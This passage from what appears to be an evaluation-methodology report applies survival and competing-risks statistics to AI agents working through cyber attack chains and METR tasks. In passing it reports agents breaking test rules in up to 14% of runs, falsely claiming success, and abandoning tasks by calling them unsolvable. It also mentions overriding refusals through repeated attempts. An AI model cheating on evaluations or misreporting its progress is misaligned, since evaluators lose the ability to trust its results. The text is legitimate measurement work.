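The regression table in the previous section records whether a run ended at a step, but not why. Its entries are the same whether the agent stalled or gave up, although developers might fix the two problems differently. Statisticians call these possible endings competing risks, because a run that has ended in one way can no longer end in another.

### Which endings count

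A run that neither finishes the chain nor uses up its token budget can end in several ways:

- The agent stalls.
- The agent gives up, which means it stops by itself without claiming to have finished.
- The agent wrongly declares success and stops.
- The agent refuses to go on because of its safety training.
- A technical fault crashes the run.
- The evaluators disqualify the run because the agent broke the rules of the test.
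- Defenders detect the agent and shut it out, if the range has defenders.

Whether each of these endings counts as an event or as censoring depends on what the evaluators want to know. They may want to know what the model can do for a determined user who restarts it after a refusal and checks its claims, or what it would do as deployed, with its usual safeguards and a user who starts it once and leaves it alone.

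| Ending | What the model can do | What it would do as deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | Event | Event |
| Giving up | Censoring, if the user would tell it to continue | Event |
| Wrongly declaring success | Censoring, if the user would send it back to work | Event |
| Refusal | Censoring | Event |
| Crash caused by the test's own equipment | Censoring | Censoring |
| Disqualification | Censoring at the first breach | Censoring at the first breach |
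| Detection | Censoring for technical skill alone, event for attacking a defended network | Event |

A crash that the agent causes counts as an event in both columns, because the same mistake could end a real attack. Disqualification counts as censoring in both, because the later steps may depend on a shortcut that exists only in the test. If the question is how often agents break the rules, the breach counts as the event instead.

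Repeating a refused run is better than censoring it, because a repeat can show how the model performs when it doesn't refuse, while censoring assumes it would have done as well as in its other runs. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused some of AISI's single challenges, and AISI got past the refusals with a small number of repeat attempts. The refused attempts still have to stay in the data when the question is how the model would perform in deployment.

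A false claim of success ends a run on a range but earns no credit, because the evaluators check each step. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. The rate on attack chains could be quite different.

In AISI's 2026 tests on single cyber challenges, five models tried to break the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Agents may be more likely to do this when stuck. The starkest case in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* came from a challenge that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. If mostly stuck agents break the rules, censoring those runs is informative and makes the model look more capable than it is.

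### Cause-specific hazards and cumulative incidence

The cause-specific hazard is the probability that a run ends at a step for one particular reason, given that it attempted the step:

h(k, j) = P(run ends at step j for reason k, given that it attempted j)

The estimate is the number of runs that ended at step j for reason k, divided by the size of the risk set. At step 4 of the eight-step example, agent A had eight runs in the risk set, of which two stalled and one gave up. Its hazards are 0.25 for stalling and 0.125 for giving up, which add to the overall hazard of 0.375.

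The cumulative incidence is the probability that a run has ended for reason k by step j. To stall at step 4, a run must first pass three steps and then stall, so each hazard is multiplied by the chance of getting that far:

F(k, j) = S(0) × h(k, 1) + S(1) × h(k, 2) + … + S(j − 1) × h(k, j)

This is the Aalen-Johansen estimator when we use the Kaplan-Meier estimate for S and the observed hazards for h. The table shows the steps at which agent A's runs ended, excluding the two that ran out of budget.

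| Step | Risk set | Stalled | Gave up | Chance of reaching the step | Added to stalling | Added to giving up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1.0000 | 0.1000 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.9000 | 0.2250 | 0.1125 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5625 | 0.1406 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.4219 | 0.1406 | 0 |
| Total | | 5 | 1 | | 0.606 | 0.113 |

Agent A therefore stalls with probability 0.606, gives up with probability 0.113 and completes the chain with probability 0.281, and the three add up to one. Of the ten runs, five stalled, one gave up, two finished and two reached the budget limit. The estimates are higher than the raw shares because the method divides the two budget-limited runs among the three outcomes.

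The figure for giving up comes from a single run. Even without censoring, one of ten runs giving up is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

*A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* warns against reading one minus the cumulative incidence of one kind of ending as the chance of avoiding every kind. For example, Agent A has a 0.394 probability of not stalling, but that includes a 0.113 probability of giving up.

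### What happens if giving up counts as censoring

An analyst who cares only about stalling might treat the run that gave up as censored and apply the Kaplan-Meier method. The estimated chance of stalling is then

1 − (9/10 × 6/8 × 3/4 × 2/3) = 0.663

*Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* notes that researchers have interpreted such figures as the probability of an event in an ideal world where the other kinds of event don't exist, which here means a world where agent A can't give up. A developer who plans to make the agent keep going might want this number, but it overstates how often the current agent stalls.

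Ignoring a competing event can cause a large error. In a study of hospital patients, *Lessons learned* estimated the chance of dying within 30 days at 0.37 when ignoring discharge as a competing event and 0.24 when accounting for it. The higher estimate is based on the assumption that patients who went home had the same risk of death as those still in hospital.

For agent A, the difference between 0.663 and 0.606 comes entirely from the run that gave up at step 4. The calculation keeps this run in the risk set at step 4, so the run counts as having passed that step and gets the same 50% chance of stalling later as other runs that passed it. Leaving the run out of the risk set at step 4, as with runs that the budget cut off, raises the estimate to 0.679, because the run could also have stalled at that step.

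Both figures assume independence, meaning that the runs an agent gives up on would otherwise have done as well as the other runs at the same step. The figure should be 0.719 if agent A gives up only on runs that would have stalled, and 0.606 if it gives up only on runs it could have finished.

More runs of the same kind can't settle this, because once an agent gives up, nobody can observe whether its run would have stalled later. *Understanding competing risks* explains more generally that such data can't identify how the hypothetical times to different events depend on each other. Analysts can make independence more plausible by comparing runs with similar records, such as the same number of tokens used, but *Calibration of cause-specific absolute risk for external validation* stresses that they still can't test it. Evaluators would have to change the experiment, for example by telling agents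 that give up to continue, much as Liu and colleagues resumed sessions that had stopped early.

The same assumption can go unnoticed in a comparison of two models. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) investigated why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 11.4 percentage points below its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of cases and the older one in 29%. On tasks where neither timed out, the newer model scored 7 points higher.

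Transluce concluded that the time limit probably explains the lower score. That is plausible, but the filter removes the tasks that took either model too long, so the 7-point lead may not hold on them. Rerunning those tasks with more time would show whether it does.

### Diagnosis and prediction

Cause-specific regression uses the same table as the previous section. To study stalling, the analyst enters 1 in the last column only if the run stalled at that step, and 0 if it passed or ended for another reason. A multinomial logistic regression, which handles outcomes with more than two categories, can model all the reasons together and prevents their hazards at a step from adding up to more than one.

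Estimating a cause-specific hazard resembles censoring the other endings, but it doesn't require the endings to be independent. *Competing Risk Analysis in Cardiovascular Outcome Trials* (2026) explains that this hazard describes only events that researchers can observe. An analyst needs to assume independence when using the hazard to estimate what would happen if the other endings didn't exist.

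Suppose a new version of agent A gives up three times as often at step 4, with a hazard of 0.375 instead of 0.125, while its hazard of stalling stays the same at every step.

| Outcome | Agent A | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 0.606 | 0.494 |
| Gives up | 0.113 | 0.338 |
| Completes the chain | 0.281 | 0.169 |

The new version stalls less often only because fewer of its runs get far enough to stall at steps 6 and 7. With enough runs, cause-specific regression would show that, among runs still in progress, the rate of stalling had not changed and the rate of giving up had risen sharply. It is the better method for diagnosis because developers could use it to find the part of the agent's behaviour that changed.

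The Fine-Gray model, which Fine and Gray published in 1999, describes how a predictor changes the cumulative incidence. It would show that the new version is less likely to stall, which is true of the results but says nothing about skill. The model uses the subdistribution hazard, which in steps is

g(k, j) = (F(k, j) − F(k, j − 1)) / (1 − F(k, j − 1))

The denominator includes runs that have already ended for a different reason. *Trends in COVID-19 hospital outcomes in England before and after vaccine introduction* (2021) used the model to study deaths in hospital, so patients who had gone home remained in the denominator even though they could no longer die in hospital during that stay. Including them lets researchers translate the hazard directly into a share of all patients.

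At step 6, both versions of agent A have a cause-specific hazard of stalling of 0.25. The subdistribution hazard is 0.208 for the original and 0.125 for the new version, because more of the new version's runs have already given up. The Fine-Gray model assumes that a predictor raises the probability of avoiding an ending to a constant power:

1 − F(k, j) for the new version = (1 − F(k, j) for agent A)^c

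*High-Dimensional Survival Analysis* (2022) describes the subdistribution hazard as useful for predicting the actual probability of an event. Medical studies often report both cause-specific and Fine-Gray (subdistribution hazard) regressions. For example, *Primary FSGS is not associated with worse kidney outcome* used cause-specific models to study what leads to kidney failure and Fine-Gray models to study the risk of it.

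Agreement between the two methods doesn't confirm either result, because they estimate different quantities. Their proportional-hazards assumptions also conflict. Two kinds of ending give two cause-specific and two subdistribution hazards, and *Multilevel competing risks in the evaluation of nosocomial infections* notes that at most two of these four can be proportional between groups. In the example, the new version's subdistribution hazard for stalling equals agent A's at steps 3 and 4 but is 60% of it at step 6. A single Fine-Gray coefficient would average over this change.

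Evaluators can also predict without the Fine-Gray model by estimating the cause-specific hazards for every reason and putting them into the cumulative incidence formula. This is usually better for attack chains, because evaluators can also use the same hazards for diagnosis. However, ten runs with five stalls and one case of giving up are too few for either regression, and a table of endings by step would be more useful.

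### Labelling endings from transcripts

Software can record a crash, an exhausted budget or a completed step, but distinguishing giving up from refusing requires reading the transcript, the record of the agent's messages and actions. Inspect Scout, a free tool that AISI built with Meridian Labs, analyzes transcripts with "scanners" that search for fixed phrases or use a language model to classify the run. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* gives the example of a scanner that separates models that refuse a task from models that can't do it.

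Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, built such a scanner for the puzzle benchmark Cybench. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed refusals that were worded differently, so they asked a language model to choose between four labels: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal. Its labels were 99.0% accurate when checked against a researcher's labels on 400 samples.

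The check also revealed a gap in the definitions. Some models had abandoned a task, claiming that it was unsolvable or that the test environment was broken. Dubois and colleagues counted this as indirect refusal, but an agent may also call a task unsolvable because it lacks the skill to solve it.

The choice affects estimates of what a model can do. If agent A's run 2 ended with such a claim, labelling the run a refusal and censoring it would raise the estimated chance of completing the chain from 0.28 to 0.32. Evaluators could make this choice visible by giving such endings their own label and publishing both estimates.

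Dubois and colleagues also filtered out incomplete runs when they prepared their data, but a survival analysis needs to keep them as censored runs.

AISI has since released Transect, which builds on Inspect Scout and places an agent's activities on a timeline. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the tool on one long AI research run. A language model labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, and all five labels agreed for 81.7% of them. These labels described activities such as debugging and writing, so the agreement rate may differ for labels of why a run ended.

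Transect can also compare the labels that several models assign. Pilditch and colleagues caution that agreement doesn't establish that a label is correct, since all the labellers may make the same mistake. Agreement can also be high by chance when one label is common. If 90% of endings are stalls, two labellers who assign labels at random in that proportion will agree 82% of the time.

A second model can review doubtful labels, but its review isn't independent because its input includes the original answer. Dubois and colleagues recommend using several human raters for labels that involve judgement, ideally without showing them the scanner's answers.

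Transect needs some changes to its settings before evaluators use it for endings:

- Its built-in scanners label phases of work and the tasks of sub-agents (helper agents that the main agent starts), so evaluators have to write their own scanner for endings.
- The built-in scanners include "none of the above" as an option, but evaluators have to add it to their own. Without it, a labeller may consistently force an unexpected ending into the wrong category.
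- If the user doesn't choose which runs to analyse, Transect selects the earliest successful one. A survival analysis has to include every run.

Evaluators should define each type of ending before they label the runs they want to compare, and test the definitions on transcripts that weren't used to develop them. They also need to record the step at which each ending occurred. For a disqualified run, that is the step of the first breach, even if a reviewer finds it days later. AISI introduced real-time monitoring for its evaluations in 2026 (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). This could make it easier to identify the step at which a breach occurred.

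### How wrong labels shift the result

Bakoyannis and Yiannoutsos (2015), in *Impact of and Correction for Outcome Misclassification in Cumulative Incidence Estimation*, found that even moderate labelling errors can seriously bias estimates of cumulative incidence, often in unpredictable ways. Estimates for rare endings are especially vulnerable. Suppose a labeller mistakes 20% of agent A's stalls for giving up and makes no other errors. The expected estimate for giving up roughly doubles, from 0.113 to 0.234, while the estimate for stalling falls from 0.606 to 0.485. The estimate for completing the chain stays at 0.281 because stalling and giving up both count as events.

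Confusing an event with censoring changes the completion estimate too. If a labeller mistakes agent A's stall at step 7 for a technical crash, the risk set at that step shrinks from three runs to two, both of which passed, and the estimated chance of completing the chain rises from 0.28 to 0.42.

Bakoyannis and Yiannoutsos propose a correction for cases where researchers know the error rates or can estimate them. For two kinds of ending with the same error rates at every step, simple algebra gives

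corrected giving up = (observed giving up − q × (1 − S)) / (1 − p − q)

Here q is the share of stalls that the labeller calls giving up, p is the share of giving up that the labeller calls stalls, and S is the chance of completing the chain. With q = 0.2 and p = 0, the formula turns 0.234 back into 0.113. If the evaluators used q = 0.1 instead, they would get 0.18, and with q = 0.3 they would get 0.03.

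An error rate estimated from a small sample of checked transcripts could easily be wrong by that much. With only ten runs per model, two people can instead each read how every run ended and label it, then publish the estimates under both sets of labels wherever they disagree.

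## Whether the failure rate really changes along a task

Labelling how runs end shows why they stop, but not whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. That matters for predicting results on longer tasks. If the failure rate falls, an agent that gets through the early steps will probably do well on the rest. If it rises, success on short tasks is weak evidence that the agent will succeed on long ones.

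Since 2025, researchers have argued about whether the failure rate changes along a task, mostly using data from METR, a research organisation. METR times software engineers on a set of tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks and estimates each agent's time horizon. Its data show whether each run succeeded, but not where the failed runs went wrong.

### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model of METR's results. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a human would need:

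S(t) = e^(−λt) = 0.5^(t/T50)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a human t minutes, λ is the hazard per minute, and T50 is the 50% time horizon, which works like a radioactive half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, had a T50 of 59 minutes, so its hazard was about 1.2% per human minute.

Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a task has a 25% chance of finishing one twice as long. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes, or 0.25 times its 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted 0.32 given the noise in the data.

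The hazard would be constant if a task consisted of many small subtasks, each with the same risk of failure per unit of length, and the agent had to pass them all. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that tasks have this structure and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

Humans did better on long tasks than the model predicts. On METR's chart, they had a success rate of about 50% on tasks of 1.5 hours and still more than 20% on tasks of 12 hours. A constant hazard would put the second figure at 0.4%. (The paper gives 6.25%, but that comes from halving the success rate each time the length doubles, whereas the model squares it.)

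### The case for a falling hazard

The Weibull distribution is the usual next step after a constant hazard, because it adds a single parameter that lets the hazard rise or fall:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

hazard at time t = (κ/s) × (t/s)^(κ − 1)

The scale s stretches or compresses the whole curve. The hazard is constant if the shape κ (kappa) is 1, falls if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1.

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the shape parameter κ was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Every model's κ was significantly below 1, which convinced Ord to give up the constant-hazard assumption in February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

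The table shows the success rates that each shape implies for agents with the same 50% horizon.

| Task length | κ = 1 (constant hazard) | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T50 / 10 | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| T50 / 4 | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| T50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 × T50 | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 × T50 | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 × T50 | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

For a given 50% horizon, a lower κ raises the success rate on tasks longer than that horizon and reduces it on shorter ones. The horizon changes most when users want high reliability. With κ = 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon, compared with 1/70 when κ = 1.

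METR's own curve, the log-logistic, also has two parameters:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply the success rate falls with task length. This curve fitted METR's data slightly better than the Weibull, but the two give very different predictions for very short and very long tasks. Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is one-twentieth of the log-logistic's, and that we can't tell from the data which is right.

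The trend over time doesn't show whether the failure rate changes along a task either. METR found that the 50% and 80% horizons were doubling at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days. A hazard that is constant along a task and keeps halving over time would explain this, but so would a Weibull curve with a fixed shape κ and a growing scale s, because every horizon then grows by the same factor.

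### How a mix of runs produces a falling hazard

A hazard calculated over many runs can fall even if it never changes for any single run. Suppose half of an agent's runs pass each step with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.80, perhaps because the agent misunderstood the network at the start. The weaker runs tend to end sooner, so the stronger ones make up a growing share of those that remain.

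| Step | Share of remaining runs that are weak | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 45% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 30% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 13% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 2% | 1.3% |

The hazard stays at 20% in every weak run and 1% in every strong run, although an evaluator who saw only the last column might conclude that the agent gets better as it goes along.

The difference between the strong and the weak runs is a form of frailty. When individual hazards are constant, the fall from one step to the next has an exact size:

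h(j) − h(j + 1) = variance of the hazards among runs attempting step j / (1 − h(j))

At step 1, the variance is 0.095², or 0.0090, and dividing it by 0.895 gives a fall of one percentage point in the pooled hazard. If the individual hazards also change, their average change is added to this effect. Because a variance can't be negative, the loss of weak runs can never raise the pooled hazard.

In *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, Vaupel and Yashin (1985) give the example of released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending falls with time since release. The rate could fall even if each prisoner's risk is constant, because some have reformed and others haven't. In their calculation, 80% of a population has a hazard of 6% and the rest a hazard of 1%, so the pooled hazard starts at 5% and falls towards 1%. They also show a case in which both groups' hazards keep rising, but the pooled hazard drops for a while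 as the frailer group dies out.

The tasks in METR's data differ, as well as the runs. Some are harder for an agent than others that take a human just as long, and a single curve for all of them averages their hazards. Ord warned in a 2025 footnote that this averaging could make a constant hazard look like a falling one.

### Why a single curve can't show the trend

Zhao turned this warning into a precise result. The simplest case is a set of tasks that each have a constant hazard, with rates that vary from task to task according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. Averaging e^(−λt) over those rates gives

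S(t) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

METR's log-logistic curve with β = 1 is an average of constant-hazard curves, as is every log-logistic curve with β below 1 and every Weibull curve with κ below 1. In a simulation where each task had a constant hazard but the hazards differed between tasks, the fitted κ was 0.53, lower than Hamilton's estimates for leading models.

To cover rising and falling hazards too, Zhao gives each task its own difficulty Z, a frailty that multiplies its hazard. The chance that a run succeeds is then

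p = e^(−Z × (t/s)^k)

Here k is the shape within a task, and κ is the shape of the curve over all tasks. A curve with shape κ can come from any k that is at least κ. A fitted κ of 0.6 therefore rules out a hazard that falls more steeply within tasks than a shape of 0.6 implies, but the hazard could still fall more gently, stay constant or rise. More data of the same kind would make the estimate of κ more precise but would not narrow the range of possible values for k.

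There is good evidence that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fitted a model to 228 METR tasks and 26 AI models in which each task has its own difficulty as well as a human time. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but difficulty barely increased with length between about 2 and 30 minutes. If this pattern were read as a survival curve, it would mean that agents almost never fail between the second and thirtieth minute of a task and then start failing again. A more likely explanation is that METR's 30-minute tasks happen to be about as hard for AI as its 2-minute ones.

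### What repeated runs add

METR usually runs an agent several times on each task. If two runs at the same task are independent apart from the difficulty they share, the chance that both succeed is p², or

e^(−2Z × (t/s)^k) = e^(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

The right-hand side is the chance that a single run succeeds on an equally difficult task that is 2^(1/k) times as long. Averaging over tasks gives the result that Zhao uses to estimate k:

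P(both runs succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

With a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If k = 2, it is as likely as succeeding once at a task of about 85 minutes.

Suppose METR's curve has β = 0.8, and consider tasks at the 50% horizon. Both runs succeed 33% of the time if k = 0.8, 36% if k = 1 and 43% if k = 2. The single-run curve is the same in all three cases.

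A higher k means more agreement between runs because a steeply rising hazard makes each task's success rate drop sharply with length. The overall curve can then be as shallow as METR's only if tasks differ greatly in difficulty, in which case the agent solves most tasks of a given length either nearly every time or almost never. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that, in METR's data, all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

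The same reasoning works for more than two runs. Merlet Echavarría, whose analysis Zhao also cites, found that the ordinary 50% horizon is about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the task length at which four runs out of four succeed half the time. In this model the ratio is 4^(1/k), so k is about 1.6, which means the hazard rises along the task.

### Whether the same steps are harder in a longer task

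Interpreting k as a trend within a task also requires the prefix assumption, which is that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a shorter task. METR has no results for the first hour of a ten-hour task, so the analysis uses results for one-hour tasks as a substitute.

Suppose 87% of runs complete a task of 24 steps and 40% complete a version with 48 steps. Under the prefix assumption, 87% of runs on the longer version passed step 24, so 46% of those finished. But perhaps the longer version was harder from the start, and only 72% passed step 24. Then 56% of those finished. The final results are the same in both cases, but in the second case the prefix assumption makes the second half look harder than it was. If the tasks don't differ in difficulty, the estimated k is 2.7 with the assumption and 1.5 without it.

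Zhao proves that final results can't reveal such a problem if they fit some model in which the assumption holds. If success falls with length, one survival curve can always fit the results, whatever happened on the early steps. The results can contradict the assumption, for example if agents succeed more often on the longer version.

A direct test needs a checkpoint. Evaluators give an agent the same problem in a short and a long version, and compare how often it gets the shared steps right. Zhao did this with arithmetic. The prompt gives a starting value and two lists of numbers, a and b, and the model repeatedly calculates

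x(k) = a(k) × x(k − 1) + b(k)

The 24-step version of each problem is the first half of the 48-step version. In the pilot, the language model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 such problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long version, a gap of 15.5 percentage points (95% interval 10.7 to 20.1). It did better on the short version for 65 problems and on the long version for 17.

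Three more comparisons on Qwen3-8B, using two new sets of 100 problems, gave gaps of 14.0, 12.8 and 9.5 points. A second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, had a gap of 31.5 points on the first 48 steps when the task grew from 48 to 96 steps. At the longer length, 69 of its 800 runs gave no readable answer and were counted as failures. Even if all 69 had got the shared steps right, the gap would be at least 22.8 points.

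With the settings its developers recommend, Qwen3-8B made most of its extra errors on the longer task near the end of the part shared with the shorter one. The failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48, even though the arithmetic in those steps was identical.

To find the cause, Zhao gave the model the long lists but asked for only the first 24 values. In one experiment, the longer lists accounted for a loss of 11.5 points and asking for more values accounted for 1.3, while the added instruction to stop at 24 improved results by 3.3, for a net loss of 9.5 points. The longer lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the gap, and asking for more values also had a clear effect.

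These results show that the prefix assumption can fail badly even when the shared steps are identical. They come from two fairly small models doing arithmetic without tools, so they don't show how large the error is in METR's data.

Agents show signs of the same problem. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) measured the share of runs that ended before the agent completed its first subtask. This share rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. *Beyond pass@1* attributes the increase to errors that lead to more errors, but a run that fails on its first subtask can't have been harmed by an error in an earlier one. A simpler explanation is that the first subtask of a long task is harder, either because it is a different subtask or because the agent has more to deal with from the start.

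### A rising hazard within runs

The arithmetic task also allows a check that doesn't need the prefix assumption, because the evaluator can see how far each run got. If the hazard is constant or falling, the second half of a task is no more dangerous than the first, so

P(passing 48 steps) ≥ P(passing 24 steps)²

Both probabilities refer to runs on the 48-step version, and the differences between them are calculated for each problem and then averaged. In the pilot, the left-hand side was on average 49.5 percentage points lower than the right. On gpt-oss-20b, with 96 steps, it was 13.2 points lower. So failures became more frequent in the second half of the run for at least some problems.

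When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the failure rate per block of six steps dropped to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as for the first 24 steps in the short version. The later steps were not harder in themselves. In the new task, the lists were shorter and the model couldn't see its earlier reasoning, and the experiment can't determine which of these differences explains the drop.

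### METR's data analysed again

Zhao applied the repeated-run method to two releases of METR's data, one with 170 tasks and one with 228. The table shows how many leading models (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes) have a 95% interval for k entirely above 1, which would mean a rising hazard.

| Data used | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
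| All tasks weighted equally | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

None of the main analyses found an interval entirely below 1 for any model. An anonymous paper that Zhao cites also found shapes above 1 in METR's data after allowing for differences between tasks. The claim that hazards fall within tasks therefore no longer has support, although these results don't disprove it.

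The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker than the first row suggests. The two releases share 155 tasks, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. The estimates also differ between releases, with k for GPT-5 at about 3.7 in the first and 2.2 in the second.

The last row is the most worrying. METR couldn't get a valid human time for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. When Zhao left out those tasks, no leading model in the second release had an interval entirely above 1. Leaving them out also changes the mix of tasks, so it isn't clear whether this or the quality of the times caused the difference.

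Runs may also agree for reasons unrelated to difficulty. If a server problem spoils every run launched in the same hour, those runs will agree and the estimate of k will be too high. Comparing only runs from different batches removes this problem, but five of the ten leading models in the second release had too few such pairs. A direct check found no extra agreement within batches, but it would usually have missed a moderate amount. Random errors in the human times would instead make k look too low.

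Even a correct estimate of k has two possible explanations. Agents may become more likely to fail as they work through a task. Or a task that takes a human twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent from the first minute, because it has more code to read or more files to search. METR's data fit both explanations, and the arithmetic experiments make the second a serious possibility.

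### Errors that lead to more errors

One reason to expect a rising hazard is that an agent works from a record of its own earlier actions, including its mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a simple adding task. They gave a model a dictionary of common words, each with an assigned number. Each turn, they supplied a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total.

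Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but their accuracy fell as the task continued. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Accuracy also fell somewhat with an error-free history, so length alone has some effect. For very large models, length alone caused almost no loss of accuracy over 100 turns, but errors in the history still did.

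Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Modern agents usually reason this way, so the effect may be smaller for them. Sinha and colleagues suggest this was partly because the models' earlier reasoning was not kept in the history. But an agent on a cyber range depends on its own notes and can't safely ignore them.

Errors also cluster in real agent runs. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, used human labels for each step of runs on software and computer-use tasks. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

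Part of this difference is probably frailty again. In the example with strong and weak runs, suppose an error doesn't end the run or affect later steps. A step would still be wrong 19% of the time after an error and 9% of the time after a correct step, because a run with an error is more likely to be weak. Differences between runs would have to be extreme to explain a ratio of more than ten, so earlier errors probably do cause some of the later ones. The experiment by Sinha and colleagues is better evidence of causation because they set the error rate themselves.

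These studies count errors that a run can survive, not the run endings that a hazard measures. An error can increase the hazard at later steps only if the run continues after it. For example, an agent might record a wrong password at step 3 of an attack chain, pass steps 4 to 8 without needing it, and then fail at step 9. Step 9 will look difficult even though the agent made the mistake at step 3.

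Such delays seem common. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model trace the origin of the failure in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median failure began 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between a failure's origin and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. A high hazard late in a chain can therefore result from early mistakes.

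### What this means for attack chains

A cyber range avoids some of these problems. Evaluators see which steps each run passed, so they don't need to use human time as a substitute for progress. They also don't need the prefix assumption, because every run attempts a chain of the same length.

A trend in those hazards is still hard to interpret. If they fall over the course of The Last Ones, the later steps may be easier, the weak runs may have dropped out, or the agent may be doing better as it learns about the network. The steps always come in the same order, so the effect of the agent's position in the chain can't be separated from the effect of the step's difficulty.

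If no runs are censored, differences between runs don't bias the estimated chance of completing the same chain. A new run is as likely to be weak as the earlier ones were, and the survival curve already reflects that mix of weak and strong runs. The differences matter when evaluators want to know how an individual run's failure rate changes along the task, or what would have happened to runs that the token budget cut off.

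Adding a frailty term to the regression model doesn't solve this for a single agent. Each run ends at most once, and a model with a separate difficulty for each step can fit any pattern of endings perfectly without frailty. The endings therefore contain no information about how much the runs differ.

Evaluators could get that information by adapting the repeated-run method. They would save each run partway, including the state of the network and the agent's record, and continue it several times from that point. If continuations of the same run have the same outcome more often than continuations of different runs, the runs differ in some lasting way.

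Suppose the evaluators save the strong and weak runs from the earlier example after step 1 and continue each for another ten steps. Two continuations of the same run would both succeed 46% of the time, compared with 30% for continuations of two different runs. The saved runs have to come from the same agent, since pooling strong and weak models would produce the same pattern.

Comparing ranges of different lengths requires the prefix assumption. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed the 7-step Cooling Tower in 30% of runs and the 32-step The Last Ones in 60%. If these rates were two points on one survival curve, the curve would rise from S(7) = 0.3 to S(32) = 0.6, but a survival curve can't rise. With ten runs on each range, chance could explain a difference this large. But the two ranges also have completely different steps, with a geometric mean pass rate of 84% on Cooling Tower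 and 98% on The Last Ones, so there is no reason to expect one curve to fit both.

Choosing ranges with similar steps would help, but the experiments on arithmetic suggest it might not be enough. A longer chain usually needs a larger network, so a scan returns more hosts and services, and the agent has to find the useful ones. That alone could make the first step harder, even if its description is the same.

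To test this, evaluators could build a short version of a range that ends at an early step and compare how often runs pass that step in the short and full versions. Keeping the whole network in both would show the effect of asking for more steps, while removing the unused hosts from the short version would show the combined effect of a longer task and a larger network. Evaluators would need about 105 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in Zhao's pilot. They could save money by stopping runs of the full version at the shared step, as long as the agent doesn't know they will.

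## Estimating the chance of completing the whole chain

The last point on the survival curve is the chance of completing the chain. On The Last Ones, it is the product of 32 pass rates:

P(complete) = p(1) × p(2) × … × p(32)

Here p(j) is the pass rate of step j, or 1 − h(j).

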